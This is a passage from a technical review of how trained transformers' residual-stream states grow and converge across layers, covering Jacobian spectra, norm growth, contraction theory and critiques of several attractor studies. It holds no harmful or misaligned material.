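The sink can also raise σmax at the layer where it forms. In the quadratic mechanism that Sun and colleagues describe, the massive write is proportional to cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the state and a trigger direction. Turning the state by a small angle Δθ changes the write by 2 tan θ · Δθ times its length. For a write of length 1,000 to a state of norm 10 at an angle of 30 degrees, a displacement of length 1 can change the write by about 115. One token in one layer could therefore produce a raw exponent of ln 115 ≈ 4.7.

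It is an open question whether this happens in Pythia-70M and 160M, although other researchers have found massive activations in Pythia-410M. The implied growth of the context's norm over all layers is a factor of roughly 70 to 400 in the 70M model and 100 to 800 in the 160M model, and a sink could contribute much of it. But a sink that forms in one or two layers could not by itself explain why training raises the exponent at every layer. Repeating the calculation with displacements and norms restricted to ordinary tokens would show how much of the result depends on the sink.

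### Jacobian spectra in larger models

Fernando and Guitchounts calculated full Jacobians for larger models, so their results describe many directions instead of only the most stretched one. For each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, they computed the Jacobian at the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia samples, then found the eigenvalues of the average Jacobian. About 98 percent of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, so most directions rotate as they grow or shrink.

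An expanding mode is an eigenvalue with |λ| above one. The share of expanding modes falls to between 17 and 30 percent in Llama's middle layers (5 to 19). This conflicts with an appendix to the paper, which gives a range of 33 to 61 percent across layers. The exact shares are uncertain, but both ranges support the conclusion that every layer has many expanding modes and many contracting ones.

These shares also depend on norm growth. If the norm grows by 4.5 percent per layer, a mode with |λ| = 1.03 expands in raw distance but contracts relative to the norm, so the relative share would include only eigenvalues with magnitude above 1.045, rather than above one. The difference could be large wherever many eigenvalues are close to one. In untrained OLMo, they cluster tightly around one at every layer after the first.

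Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the average Jacobians to follow displacements to the end of the network, then calculated the effective rank of the product. Effective rank is e to the power of the entropy of the shares pᵢ = σᵢ²/Σσⱼ², where the σᵢ are the singular values. It equals n if n singular values are equal and the rest are zero. In Llama, it is about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the product of all 32 layers. For Gemma's full product, it is 5.9.

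One paper concludes that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive to the end of the network. Effective rank does not support this, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values. If seven singular values were 1,000 and all the others were 2, the effective rank would be 7.2, although every displacement would at least double in length. A low effective rank shows that the outputs of different displacements become aligned with a few directions, not that displacements shrink. Dividing every Jacobian by the growth of the norm scales all its singular values equally, so it leaves the effective rank unchanged.

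Untrained OLMo, the control, has an effective rank of about 4,006 for the last layer and 326 for the full product. After training, the full product's effective rank is 42 in the paper's main text and 55.5 in an appendix table. This is a six- to eightfold fall from initialization, although the paper reports two orders of magnitude. The true fall may be larger, because the calculation kept only 512 singular values of each product, which caps the untrained figure. The same limit applies to the 436 for Llama's last layer.

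A further test separated the eigenvalues of each Jacobian from its non-normal part. Removing the non-normal part while keeping the eigenvalues raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45, and doubling the non-normal part lowered the rank to 2.5. OLMo and Gemma responded similarly. The size of the product of the Jacobians grew by several orders of magnitude as the non-normal part increased. In these linearized networks, a low effective rank therefore goes with strong amplification of a few displacements, which is hard to describe as contraction in raw distance.

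Two simplifications limit how well the matrices describe a real forward pass. The product of average Jacobians does not correspond to any actual trajectory, because averaging partly removes expanding directions that vary from text to text. The calculation also ran each block on a single token, which can attend only to itself. In real text, much of a token's attention goes to the attention sink, so the single-token calculation exaggerates how strongly attention feeds a token's own content back to it. It also omits changes in the attention weights, because the weight on a lone token is always one.

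### Why norm growth brings the Jacobian closer to the identity

A pre-norm block computes h + f(N(h)). Let A be the matrix that gives the response of f to a small change in the normalized copy. With the Jacobian of RMSNorm from the previous section, the block's Jacobian is

J = I + (√d/r) A (I − uuᵀ)

where r is the norm of the state and u its direction. The identity comes from the state that the block passes on unchanged. If A stays the same while r grows, the second term shrinks as 1/r and J approaches the identity. Growth by a factor of 4.9, as in GPT-2 XL between layers 5 and 41, would reduce the second term to about a fifth.

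But A can change with depth. If later blocks have larger output weights, both their writes and A grow, and J does not approach the identity if A grows as fast as the norm. J's distance from the identity therefore depends more on the size of the write relative to the state than on the norm alone. In the Llama 3.1 models, this relative size drops near the middle of the network and stays low until the last few layers, so their Jacobians should move toward the identity. In GPT-2 XL, the writes grow at about the same rate as the norm, so its Jacobians should move toward the identity much less.

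Fernando and Guitchounts observed such a movement in Llama. They compared the Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of J and R = J − I, the part that the layer adds to the identity. The ratio ‖R‖/‖J‖ fell from 0.963 to 0.518 with depth. If the diagonal entries of R average zero, R changed a random displacement of length 1 by about 3.6 early in the network and 0.6 late, a sixfold fall. With a constant A, norm growth of about 6 percent per layer over 30 layers would be enough to produce this fall.

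The same movement explains most of the rise in symmetry that Fernando and Guitchounts report. Their self-alignment score measures the overlap between the 64 input directions that J stretches most and the corresponding output directions. It equals one for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama it rises from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29, while the score for R alone stays below about 0.20. They therefore attribute the symmetry of late layers to the identity, and norm growth is a plausible reason the identity dominates there.

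Untrained OLMo fits this account. Its self-alignment averages 0.64 in the first five layers, 0.95 in the middle and 0.98 in the late layers, as expected if the norm grows while writes keep a fixed size. Training lowers these averages to 0.43, 0.65 and 0.86, so the climb toward symmetry spans more of the network. Fernando and Guitchounts classify this longer climb as learned. Norm growth could still be the cause, because training also changes how the norm grows, from roughly a square-root curve to an exponential one in the pre-norm models that *Peri-LN* tracked.

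The formula may need adjusting for OLMo 3. If OLMo 3 normalizes only the output of each block, as OLMo 2 does, then attention on a single token is a linear map followed by a normalization, and the factor 1/r still holds exactly. For an MLP block, the factor would then hold only approximately.

Norm growth can't explain another part of the late-layer pattern, the rise in the condition number, σmax/σmin, which is one for the identity. In Llama, it falls from about a million in early layers to between 100 and 1,000 in the middle, then rises to between 100,000 and a million in late layers. Late layers must therefore respond strongly to a few directions, or almost cancel them, even as they change the typical direction less. Multiplying ‖R‖ by the norm of the state at each layer would give an estimate of how much norm growth contributes to the decline in ‖R‖. If the product were constant, norm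 growth would account for the whole decline.

### Changing the norm used to measure a displacement

The Euclidean norm is only one way to measure a displacement. A researcher might divide each coordinate by its typical size, so that a few large coordinates do not dominate. Suppose a(v) and b(v) are two norms of this kind that stay the same at every layer, and that their ratio b(v)/a(v) varies by at most a factor K over all directions. For a displacement that starts as v(0) and becomes v(L) after L layers,

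b(v(L))/b(v(0)) ≤ K · a(v(L))/a(v(0))

and the same holds with a and b exchanged. Taking logarithms and dividing by L shows that the two exponents differ by at most log(K)/L.

This difference vanishes as L goes to infinity, so textbooks can treat the sign of a Lyapunov exponent as a property of the system and not of the norm, but it remains in a transformer, which has finitely many layers. If K is 100, for example because the coordinate weights range from 0.1 to 10, the exponents can differ by 0.14 per layer over 32 layers. This is about three times the rate of norm growth in GPT-2 XL, and the maximum difference would fall below 0.01 only after about 460 layers. For the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, K = 11 is enough to offset a relative exponent of 0.2. The sign of such a small exponent therefore means little unless it is the same under several reasonable norms.

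A displacement reaches the limit only if it starts in a direction that one norm weights lightly and ends in a direction that the same norm weights heavily. Dividing by the norm of the state, by contrast, lowers the exponent of every displacement by the average rate of norm growth. If the norm grows by a steady 4.5 percent per layer, the exponent is 0.044 lower after 48 layers and would still be 0.044 lower after 4,800.

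Under the square-root law, the shift approaches zero as depth increases, so raw and relative exponents would agree in an infinitely deep untrained network. If the writes are orthogonal and each has the same norm as the initial state, the shift after L layers is log(√(1 + L))/L, which is 0.055 for 32 layers and 0.0035 for 1,000. At the depth of a real model, square-root growth can therefore shift the exponent by more than the exponential growth in GPT-2 XL does.

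### Contraction theory and its bounded metrics

Contraction theory gives a precise version of the claim that all nearby trajectories converge. Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine set it out in *On Contraction Analysis for Non-linear Systems* (1998). The theory allows the measure of length to vary with time and state. In a network, one chooses an invertible matrix Θ(ℓ) at each layer and measures a small displacement δ by the length of Θ(ℓ)δ. The matrix Θ(ℓ)ᵀΘ(ℓ) is called the metric. In these coordinates, the layer's Jacobian becomes

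F(ℓ) = Θ(ℓ+1) J(ℓ) Θ(ℓ)⁻¹

The system is contracting in a region if the largest singular value of F(ℓ) stays below some fixed number less than one everywhere in that region. Small displacements then shrink exponentially.

For this conclusion to hold in Euclidean distance, the metric must stay between two fixed positive bounds. Without the lower bound, the measured length could shrink only because the metric shrinks. The upper bound limits how much the displacement can grow before the exponential decay outweighs that growth.

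Dividing by the residual norm corresponds to choosing Θ(ℓ) = I/‖x(ℓ)‖. The logarithm of F's largest singular value then equals Farid's relative exponent. This metric tends to zero if the norm grows without limit, so it violates the lower bound. A negative relative exponent at every layer would show that displacements shrink relative to the state, but their raw lengths could still increase. In the 48-layer example, the raw distance grew by 2 percent per layer.

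In a network of fixed depth, the requirement by itself rules out little, because any finite set of norms has a smallest and a largest value. The size of the bounds matters instead, so a researcher who reports contraction in such a metric should also report the total growth of the norm.

Another option is to treat the state's direction as its own dynamical system and measure distances as angles, which don't need rescaling as the norm grows. In a pre-norm transformer, how far each write turns the state depends on the state's norm, so the analysis must also track the norm or treat it as a given external input.

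### Assumed contraction and measured exponents

The one-sided Lipschitz condition that Fein-Ashley assumes requires the update f to satisfy

⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ ≤ λ‖x − y‖²

for every pair of states, with a negative constant λ. His proof that perturbations decay concerns one fixed update applied at every layer, with no normalization. A pre-norm block can't meet the condition. If y = 2x, both states have the same normalized copy, so the block writes the same vector to both and the left side is zero, while the right side is negative. The two states remain exactly as far apart as they were.

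A pre-norm block leaves a displacement along u unchanged, so the block's Jacobian always has an eigenvalue of one. Its largest singular value is therefore at least one, and the same lower bound holds for the Jacobian's size under any other fixed norm. No single pre-norm block contracts all raw displacements, though a later block may shrink a displacement that an earlier one left unchanged.

Step size is a separate problem, because Fein-Ashley multiplies each of N updates by 1/N, whereas a transformer adds each write at full size. The linear update with rows (−1, −2) and (2, −1) satisfies his condition with λ = −1. In continuous time, it shrinks every displacement exponentially, but with steps of size one, it doubles the length of every displacement at each layer. Even with small steps, displacements in this example shrink more slowly than his theorem for separate layers states. The theorem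 gives a rate of e^λ per unit of time, but its proof drops a term that is small only if the rotation is weak. One of his experiments confirms that the small-step approximation converges in a ten-dimensional linear system built to be stable, but this provides no evidence about trained transformers.

Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, studied trained networks that apply one attention layer repeatedly with the same weights. Their main architecture adds the attention output and the original input to the state, then applies RMSNorm to the sum. This keeps the state's norm nearly constant from loop to loop, so raw and relative exponents almost coincide. Because every loop applies the same map, fixed points and long-run exponents have their usual meaning.

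They prove that normalization limits the stretching. If every token's vector has length at least R just before the normalization, the largest singular value of the loop's Jacobian is at most

(g/R)(1 + η‖J_attn‖)

where g is the largest learned gain in absolute value, η is the step size and ‖J_attn‖ is the largest singular value of the attention layer's Jacobian. The factor 1/R comes from the normalization, as in a pre-norm block. Here, however, it multiplies the whole updated state, including the part carried over from the previous loop. Normalization can therefore shrink the entire displacement, which it can't do in a pre-norm block.

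Tomihari and Karakida trained such models to solve Sudoku puzzles with 16 loops and varied the step size and the size of the weights. Only models with normalization reached high accuracy, and their exponents clustered near zero. The largest exponent of successful models was slightly positive, at about 0.1. Models with symmetric weights, whose state provably moves steadily down an energy function, had negative exponents and lower accuracy. The results were similar for image classification and a language modeling task. These networks had no MLP blocks and no causal mask, so they differ considerably from the language models in the other studies.

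An exponent of 0.1 would enlarge the most sensitive displacement about fivefold over 16 loops, whereas contraction in every direction would shrink it. A change of fixed norm with K = 5 could offset that growth over so few steps, so the comparison between models is stronger evidence. The models designed to converge did worse, so strict contraction does not appear necessary for good performance on these tasks and may be a disadvantage.

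Whether these results agree with Farid's also depends on the normalization. The raw whole-stack exponents of trained Pythia, 0.58 and about 1.1 per layer, suggest far more expansion than in recurrent attention. After subtracting norm growth, the implied exponents are 0.03 to 0.2 for Pythia-160M and 0.2 to 0.4 for Pythia-70M, much closer to Farid's 0.1. The agreement is only approximate, because a layer with an MLP does more than one loop of attention does, and a sink token may have distorted the norm used in the correction.

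## Studies of convergence between natural trajectories

Several studies run different texts through an unaltered model and compare the resulting states. Unlike Jacobian analysis, this method uses only states that the model actually reaches. But convergence between these natural trajectories is weak evidence for an attractor, because two texts with similar content can produce nearby states without one.

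### Related prompts in three small models

Pandey and colleagues calculated their convergence index for GPT-2 (12 layers), TinyLlama (22 layers) and Qwen2.5 1.5B (28 layers). The index is the mean distance between groups of related prompts minus the mean distance within a group. The example prompts they print are single words, such as "cat", "ferry" and "grief". The index is near zero in the early layers and rises from about the middle of each network. It peaks at 0.41 in GPT-2 (around layers 9 and 10), 0.58 in TinyLlama (layers 17 to 19) and 0.53 in Qwen2.5 (layers 23 and 24).

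The formula for the index uses raw states, but according to a note on the results, Pandey and colleagues first rescaled each prompt's average state to length one. The norm of the residual stream in GPT-2 small grows by a factor of 4.3 over the layers that *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) analyzes. Because the index is a difference of distances, it would also grow 4.3-fold if it were computed from raw states and no state changed direction. With unit vectors it would stay the same, so norm growth doesn't directly produce the reported peaks.

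Two unit vectors are 1.41 apart if they are perpendicular and never more than 2 apart. An index of 0.41 means the groups are at least 0.41 apart on average, or roughly 24 degrees, so the prompts have not all collapsed onto one direction. The index constrains distances within a group less tightly. If the groups were perpendicular to each other, members of the same group could still be 1.00 apart, which is an angle of 60 degrees.

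### Differences and ratios of distances

The table gives three invented cases in which the index and the distance within a group change in different ways. The distances are between unit vectors, measured at an early layer and again at a late one.

| | Between groups | Within a group | Index | Late distance within a group, divided by early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related prompts converge | 1.20 → 1.20 | 1.15 → 0.70 | 0.05 → 0.50 | 0.61 |
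| All prompts move apart | 0.50 → 1.20 | 0.45 → 0.70 | 0.05 → 0.50 | 1.56 |
| All prompts converge | 1.20 → 0.30 | 1.15 → 0.25 | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.22 |

The index rises by the same amount in the first two cases, but related prompts contract in one and expand in the other. In the third case, related prompts contract the most, but the index doesn't change.

Let B be the distance between groups and W the distance within a group, and suppose they change by factors of b and w from one layer to a later one. The index rises whenever (b − 1)B is greater than (w − 1)W, while contraction within the group requires w to be less than one, and neither condition implies the other.

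One advantage of the ratio W/B is that norm growth doesn't change it if all states are affected equally, because a factor that multiplies all distances cancels out. The ratio falls when w is less than b, which means the group has become tighter relative to the others. In the second case of the table, it falls from 0.90 to 0.58 even though related prompts have moved apart. Only W itself, reported at each layer, shows whether they contract.

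Pandey and colleagues also include two-dimensional projections in which scattered points gather into compact clusters. These projections suggest that W falls, but two coordinates leave out much of the distance between states. Pandey and colleagues say that none of their numerical results depend on the projections.

They also found expansion when they tracked the distance between two uses of an ambiguous word, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and in one about money. In GPT-2 this distance rose from 0.11 to 0.67. For matched pairs with an unambiguous word, it changed by a factor of only 1.1. These pairs showed no sign of contraction either, but they began so close together that there was little room for it. The graph shows a ratio of 6.5 for ambiguous words, which its caption attributes to "mock data", while the text gives 5.6 for GPT-2, so it is somewhat unclear which of the published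 values come from the models.

### What the controls rule out

When Pandey and colleagues assigned the prompts to groups at random, the peak index fell to between 0.02 and 0.03. This is good evidence that the grouping by meaning is real, but it can't distinguish between the three cases in the table, because random labels make the expected distances between and within groups equal in all three.

They also shuffled the order of the layers, which eliminated the index's steady rise. But shuffling would do this to any quantity that rises with depth, including the norm. A third control, random embeddings, also removed the effect. This links the separation to what the model has learned, but a trained model could separate the groups by pushing them apart.

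How the software handles the first token may matter more than any of these controls. If a prompt is a single token and the software adds no BOS token, that token is likely to be the sink, and the average state is then the sink state. The states for all such prompts would point in almost the same direction through the middle of the network, so the index would stay close to zero until a late block cancelled the massive activation. It would then rise whether or not the model had any attractors.

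This account doesn't fit the Qwen2.5 result well. Qwen2.5-7B cancels its massive activations only in the last two of its 28 layers. If the 1.5B version does the same, an index of 0.53 at layers 23 and 24 would be too high for averages dominated by sink states. A replication that reports the index with and without the first token would settle this.

### Paraphrases of one document

Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, studied longer texts and reported both distances, so we can calculate their difference and ratio. He used a 609-word Russian document that specifies an AI agent's identity, meaning its priorities, memory and style of reasoning. He compared this document and seven handwritten paraphrases of it with seven documents of similar length and format that describe other agents, such as a legal advisor and a fitness coach. He averaged the states of all tokens in each document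 and measured cosine distance at layers 8, 16 and 24 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 32 layers. He repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 9B Instruct.

| | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, within the paraphrase group | 0.0106 | 0.0121 | 0.0070 |
| Llama, between that group and other agents | 0.0260 | 0.0329 | 0.0221 |
| Llama, difference | 0.0154 | 0.0208 | 0.0151 |
| Llama, ratio | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
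| Gemma, within the paraphrase group | 0.0035 | 0.0032 | 0.0027 |
| Gemma, between that group and other agents | 0.0107 | 0.0082 | 0.0075 |
| Gemma, difference | 0.0072 | 0.0050 | 0.0048 |
| Gemma, ratio | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

In Llama, the cosine distance between paraphrases falls by 34 percent from layer 8 to layer 24, or about 19 percent in angle. The cosine distance between the paraphrases and documents about different agents also falls, by 15 percent. The ratio of the first distance to the second therefore falls only from 0.41 to 0.32, and the difference between them, which Pandey and colleagues used as their form of measure, is almost the same at layer 24 as at layer 8.

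In Gemma, the other agents' documents contract by 30 percent and the paraphrases by 23 percent, so the ratio rises slightly. If the paraphrases were falling into an attractor of their own, we would expect them to approach each other faster than they approach other documents. Gemma's decline in distance looks more like a general increase in anisotropy, the tendency of states from unrelated inputs to point in similar directions.

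Vasilenko claims only that the paraphrases occupy a small region, not that a fixed point pulls individual states toward it. He also found that paraphrases of a second agent's document form a tight cluster, so clustering isn't unique to the first agent's document.

The effect depends on pooling. When Vasilenko used only the last token of each document, the average distances at layer 8 were 0.234 within the group and 0.238 between groups, and he found no significant separation at any layer. The pooled distances are at most about a tenth as large, because averaging more than a thousand states removes most of what is specific to each position. The shared sink state probably reduces them further. Gahtan and colleagues found that the norm of the first token in Llama-3.1-8B peaks at 310 times the usual level. Leaving this token out moved their effective-depth result for the model from 24 to 41 percent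 below the baseline. But if the sink's share of the average shrinks with depth, the pooled documents would move apart, so the sink is unlikely to have caused the contraction in Llama.

*Identity as Attractor* takes its approach from *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (2026), which estimates a concept's attractor as the average state of prompts about that concept. The 2026 paper uses the layer where these averages are far apart and each prompt's state is close to its own concept's average. But every group of states has an average, and some layer will always separate the groups best. The procedure can find a useful representation of a concept, but it does not test whether states move toward the average or return to it after being displaced.

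### The own-endpoint problem

Another approach is to measure how far each state is from the endpoint of its own trajectory. This distance is always zero at the last layer, just as the DINOv2 similarity curves always end at one. It must therefore fall at some point in any network, even one with random weights, so the fall is not evidence that different trajectories converge.

A random walk illustrates this. Suppose two trajectories start at zero and each of 32 layers adds a unit vector to each trajectory, with all 64 vectors orthogonal. After layer ℓ, each trajectory is √(32 − ℓ) from its own endpoint and √(32 + ℓ) from the other's, and the two states are √(2ℓ) apart.

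| After layer | To own endpoint | To the other endpoint | Between the two states | Cosine with own endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.57 | 5.74 | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 4.90 | 6.32 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 6.93 | 5.66 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 2.83 | 7.48 | 6.93 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 1 |

Both trajectories approach their endpoints smoothly, by raw distance and by angle, but the raw distance between them grows at every layer and the angle between them stays at 90 degrees. A plot of each trajectory's distance to its own endpoint alone would therefore show steady convergence, even though the system does not attract trajectories.

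Shin and colleagues found similar behavior in two trained models, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. For ordinary tokens, the cosine similarity between a token's states at two layers falls as the layers get further apart. Including the nearly stationary sink token in an average makes tokens appear to approach their endpoints earlier than they do.

A state can also be compared with the endpoints of other texts. If it moves closer to its own endpoint than to those, it has become more specific to its own text, but this doesn't require an attractor. In the random walk, each state is closer to its own endpoint than to the others from the first layer on, because the endpoint still includes everything the first layer added.

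### Own and alternative endpoints in six models

Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams*, made this comparison in Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They ran 1,024 web-text passages of 256 tokens each through every model and recorded the last token's state after each layer. Each passage thus has its own endpoint and 1,023 alternatives from the other passages. They measured raw distance and cosine distance and did not pool tokens, so a sink at the start of the passage can't enter the comparison directly.

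Their graphs show raw distances divided by the norm of the trajectory's own endpoint. This norm is the same at every layer, so dividing by it doesn't change the contraction ratios.

An alternative endpoint is a competitor if it is closer to the current state than the state's own endpoint is. The set of competitors shows how specific the state has become. If there are 500 competitors, about half of the alternatives are closer to the state than its own endpoint is, and if there are none, its own endpoint is the closest.

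In all six models, a trajectory is closer to its own endpoint than to the average alternative from the first layer on, by both distances. But by raw distance, five of the models keep hundreds of competing endpoints through much of their depth. By cosine distance, the number often falls earlier. A random walk shows much the same average preference, so the preference is little evidence of attraction. The number of remaining competitors is more informative, because a random walk through several thousand dimensions would leave almost none after the first layer.

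Mudarisov and colleagues checked how much of the early preference comes from simpler similarities. Excluding endpoints from the same document changed the cosine-distance results little, but on average only about six alternatives per passage came from the same document. The last input token mattered more. In a separate sample of 2,000 passages, they compared each state with 39 endpoints of passages that ended in the same token and 39 that ended in a different one. After the first layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, 36 percent of the same-token endpoints were competitors by cosine distance, compared with 6 percent of the others. In Gemma-7B, the shares were 25 and 6 percent. An early state is therefore distinguished largely by its token, although some preference for its own endpoint remains among passages that share that token.

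### Why competitors persist by raw distance

Norm growth can explain many of the competitors that remain by raw distance. Let x be the current state, y its own endpoint and z an alternative. Squaring and expanding the two distances shows that z is a competitor when

2⟨x, z − y⟩ > ‖z‖² − ‖y‖²

If x is much shorter than the endpoints, the left side is small and the comparison depends mostly on the norms of y and z. Almost every alternative shorter than the passage's own endpoint is then a competitor, whatever its direction. In any pair of passages, one endpoint is shorter than the other, so on average half of the alternatives, about 511 of 1,023, would be competitors even if the states carried no information about their endpoints.

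For example, suppose a state's own endpoint has norm 100 and an alternative endpoint has norm 97. When the state has norm 10, its cosine with its own endpoint must exceed its cosine with the alternative by about 0.3 before the alternative stops being a competitor. When the state has norm 50, a difference of about 0.06 is enough. The state can therefore lose competitors as its norm grows, even if its direction doesn't change.

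Two of the published results fit this explanation. When Mudarisov and colleagues removed the component of each state along its token's embedding, the share of competitors by raw distance after the first layer was close to one half in five models. Gemma-7B, the model that loses its raw-distance competitors early, has states with large norms from the start. The explanation remains an inference, because testing it directly would require the norms of each model's states and endpoints.

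### Plateaus in raw distance

In the middle layers of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the raw distance to the own endpoint hardly changes while the direction of the state moves closer to that of the endpoint. Let r be the norm of the state, R the norm of its endpoint and c the cosine between them. The law of cosines gives

raw distance²/R² = (r/R)² + 1 − 2(r/R)c

A state whose norm r is much smaller than its endpoint's norm R is always about R away from that endpoint. If r is a tenth of R, the distance lies between 0.9R and 1.1R whatever the state's direction, so a large improvement in direction has little effect on the distance.

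The distance can also remain constant. Mudarisov and colleagues describe a path on which r/R = 2c, so the first and last terms of the formula cancel and leave a distance of R. As the state gets longer, it turns toward the endpoint but stays on a sphere that is centered on the endpoint and passes through zero.

| Cosine c | r/R | Angle | Raw distance/R | Raw distance/r | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
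| 0.10 | 0.20 | 84.3° | 1 | 5.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 75.5° | 1 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 63.3° | 1 | 1.11 | 0.55 |

From the first row to the last, the norm grows 4.5-fold, about as much as in GPT-2 small. The raw distance to the endpoint stays the same, while the cosine distance falls to 61 percent of its initial value and the distance relative to the state's current norm falls to 22 percent. The path shows only that the raw distance can plateau while the state's direction moves closer to the endpoint's. It doesn't show that r/R stays close to 2c in Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B.

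### Straight paths and new competitors

The simplest form of convergence would be a straight line from the current state to the endpoint. Mudarisov and colleagues prove that a state on such a path can lose competitors but never gain one. Define the margin of an alternative z as

m(x) = ‖x − z‖² − ‖x − y‖²

which is negative exactly when z is a competitor. The terms in ‖x‖² cancel, so m changes linearly as x moves along a straight line. At the endpoint, where x = y, the margin is ‖y − z‖², which can't be negative. Every later margin on the path is a weighted average of the current margin and this final one. If the current margin is zero or positive, all later ones are too.

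The proof for cosine distance is the same, with the margin ⟨x, y/‖y‖ − z/‖z‖⟩. The norm of x affects the size of this margin but not its sign.

In the trained models, new competitors appear by cosine distance even over layers where the average number of competitors falls. This turnover is most sustained in Qwen2.5-1.5B. By raw distance, few new competitors appear through much of the depth, and most changes in the late layers are competitors dropping out. We would also expect this if the endpoints' fixed norms largely determine which alternatives are competitors while the state's norm is small.

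The new competitors show that the affected trajectories don't go straight to their endpoints. This isn't evidence against attractors, because states can spiral into an attracting point and pass close to other endpoints on the way. Straight paths wouldn't have been evidence for attractors either, because layers that add the same vector to every state also produce them.

### Sharp falls in the number of competitors

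A sudden drop in the number of competitors can look like a sudden contraction. Mudarisov and colleagues show why it need not be one. If the alternatives point in random directions in a space of D dimensions, and the state has a cosine of a with its own endpoint, the expected share of competitors is approximately

1 − Φ(a√D)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With 1,000 dimensions and 1,023 alternatives, a cosine of 0.01 leaves about 385 competitors, a cosine of 0.05 leaves 58, and a cosine of 0.10 leaves fewer than one. Over the same range, the cosine distance to the own endpoint falls only from 0.99 to 0.90. The count is therefore a sensitive measure of whether a state can be told apart from others, but it greatly exaggerates how far the state has moved.

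Real endpoints don't point in random directions. To test how much this matters, Mudarisov and colleagues fitted several statistical distributions to the endpoints alone and used each one to generate artificial substitutes for trajectories from other documents. In Gemma-7B, assuming evenly spread directions gave a share of competitors that was off by a factor of about 80 on average, while the two best distributions were off by a factor of about 1.3. The number of competitors depends heavily on how the endpoints are arranged, so differences in this number between models don't measure differences in contraction.

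The remaining competitors need not be similar to one another. In a small geometric example from the paper, the number of competitors falls from three to two, but the average cosine distance between them rises from 0.43 to 0.50 because the endpoint that drops out was close to one of the others.

Most of these measures compare a moving state with fixed points. Contraction between two texts is instead measured by the distance between their states at the same layer. Mudarisov and colleagues also calculated this distance, both relative to the average norm and as cosine distance. They say the spread of the states depends on the architecture, and they don't claim that texts generally converge. Other researchers can't yet check the numbers because the project's files don't include the code, recorded states or random seeds.

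### Movement toward dense regions

If trajectories gather around attractors, states should tend to move toward regions where other states are dense. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, tested this in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using passages of up to 128 tokens from about 25,000 Wikipedia articles. For each token in the vocabulary, he averaged the states at all positions where it was the next token. In Pythia-160M this gave 25,268 average trajectories, which he studied mainly in 16 dimensions chosen to keep most of the variation.

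At each layer, Quemy estimated the direction in which the density of states increases most steeply and compared it with the next step of each trajectory. In Pythia-160M, the steps pointed toward higher density for 48 percent of the tokens, and for 49 percent when each step was paired with the density direction of another token. The result was similar for individual states, where the alignment exceeded that of shuffled pairs by only 0.05. In an artificial system built to follow the density, the difference was 0.90.

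This is fairly strong evidence that states in these two small models do not generally move toward crowded regions, but the test used raw coordinates. Norm growth can enlarge the whole cloud of states and so add outward movement to many steps. This movement could hide a tendency for the states' directions to converge. Repeating the test on unit vectors would show whether it does.

Tokens also tend to keep their positions relative to one another. A token whose average state starts close to the mean direction tends to end close to it (rank correlation 0.76), and tokens in sparse regions tend to stay in sparse regions. The rank correlation for the norm is only −0.17, so a token that starts with a large norm does not tend to end with one. The preserved ranks are compatible with a uniform contraction of the whole cloud, but they make it unlikely that tokens from sparse regions fall into a few dense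 clusters.

A simulation by Quemy suggests that persistent differences between tokens keep the trajectories apart. He fitted a rule for the average step at each position, then generated artificial trajectories from the real starting points, adding fresh random noise at each layer. In the middle of the network, their spread was only 0.53 times that of the real ones, which he says matches earlier simulations from *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models* (2024). When he instead gave each artificial trajectory the part of one real token's steps that the rule did not explain, the spread was between 0.93 and 1.19 times the real one until the final transition. The average rule alone would draw states too close together, and the fresh noise does not reproduce the persistent differences that counteract this.

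## Perturbation experiments and the return to a trajectory

Comparing two runs of the same text, with a state displaced in the second, tests for an attractor more directly than comparing two texts, because the displacement causes every later difference between the runs. If the second run returns to the original trajectory, that is direct evidence of attraction, but only for that text, displacement and set of layers.

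The angle between the two runs can also shrink when no block responds to the displacement, because the norm grows. This dilution differs from active correction, in which later blocks write something that cancels the displacement.

### Choosing a displacement

A researcher can give the displacement the same length at every layer or make it a fixed fraction of the state's norm. In GPT-2 XL, a small tangential displacement of fixed length would rotate the state by an angle about 4.9 times smaller at layer 41 than at layer 5.

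*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) scales its noise to the norm of the state. The paper attributes the low robustness of the StarCoder and Pythia models to their long states, which make the absolute noise larger. But if all the states and writes of a pre-norm model were ten times longer, noise ten times larger would have the same effect, so absolute size can't be the whole explanation. The length of the early state relative to later writes may matter more, because comparatively short writes dilute the noise less.

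The direction of a perturbation can be random or come from data. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes a case where this choice changed the conclusion. Wes Gurnee replaced early states with approximate reconstructions and found that this affected predictions more than moving the states equally far in a random direction. Lee and Heimersheim later found that the reconstruction errors were not unusually harmful compared with more realistic baselines.

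A random direction has almost no radial part, but a direction toward another real state can have a large one. If two states have equal norms and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the vector from the first to the second has a radial part that points opposite the first state and is about 32 percent of the vector's length. Moving the first state along this vector shortens it as well as turning it. Researchers can avoid this by removing the radial part and rotating the state at constant norm.

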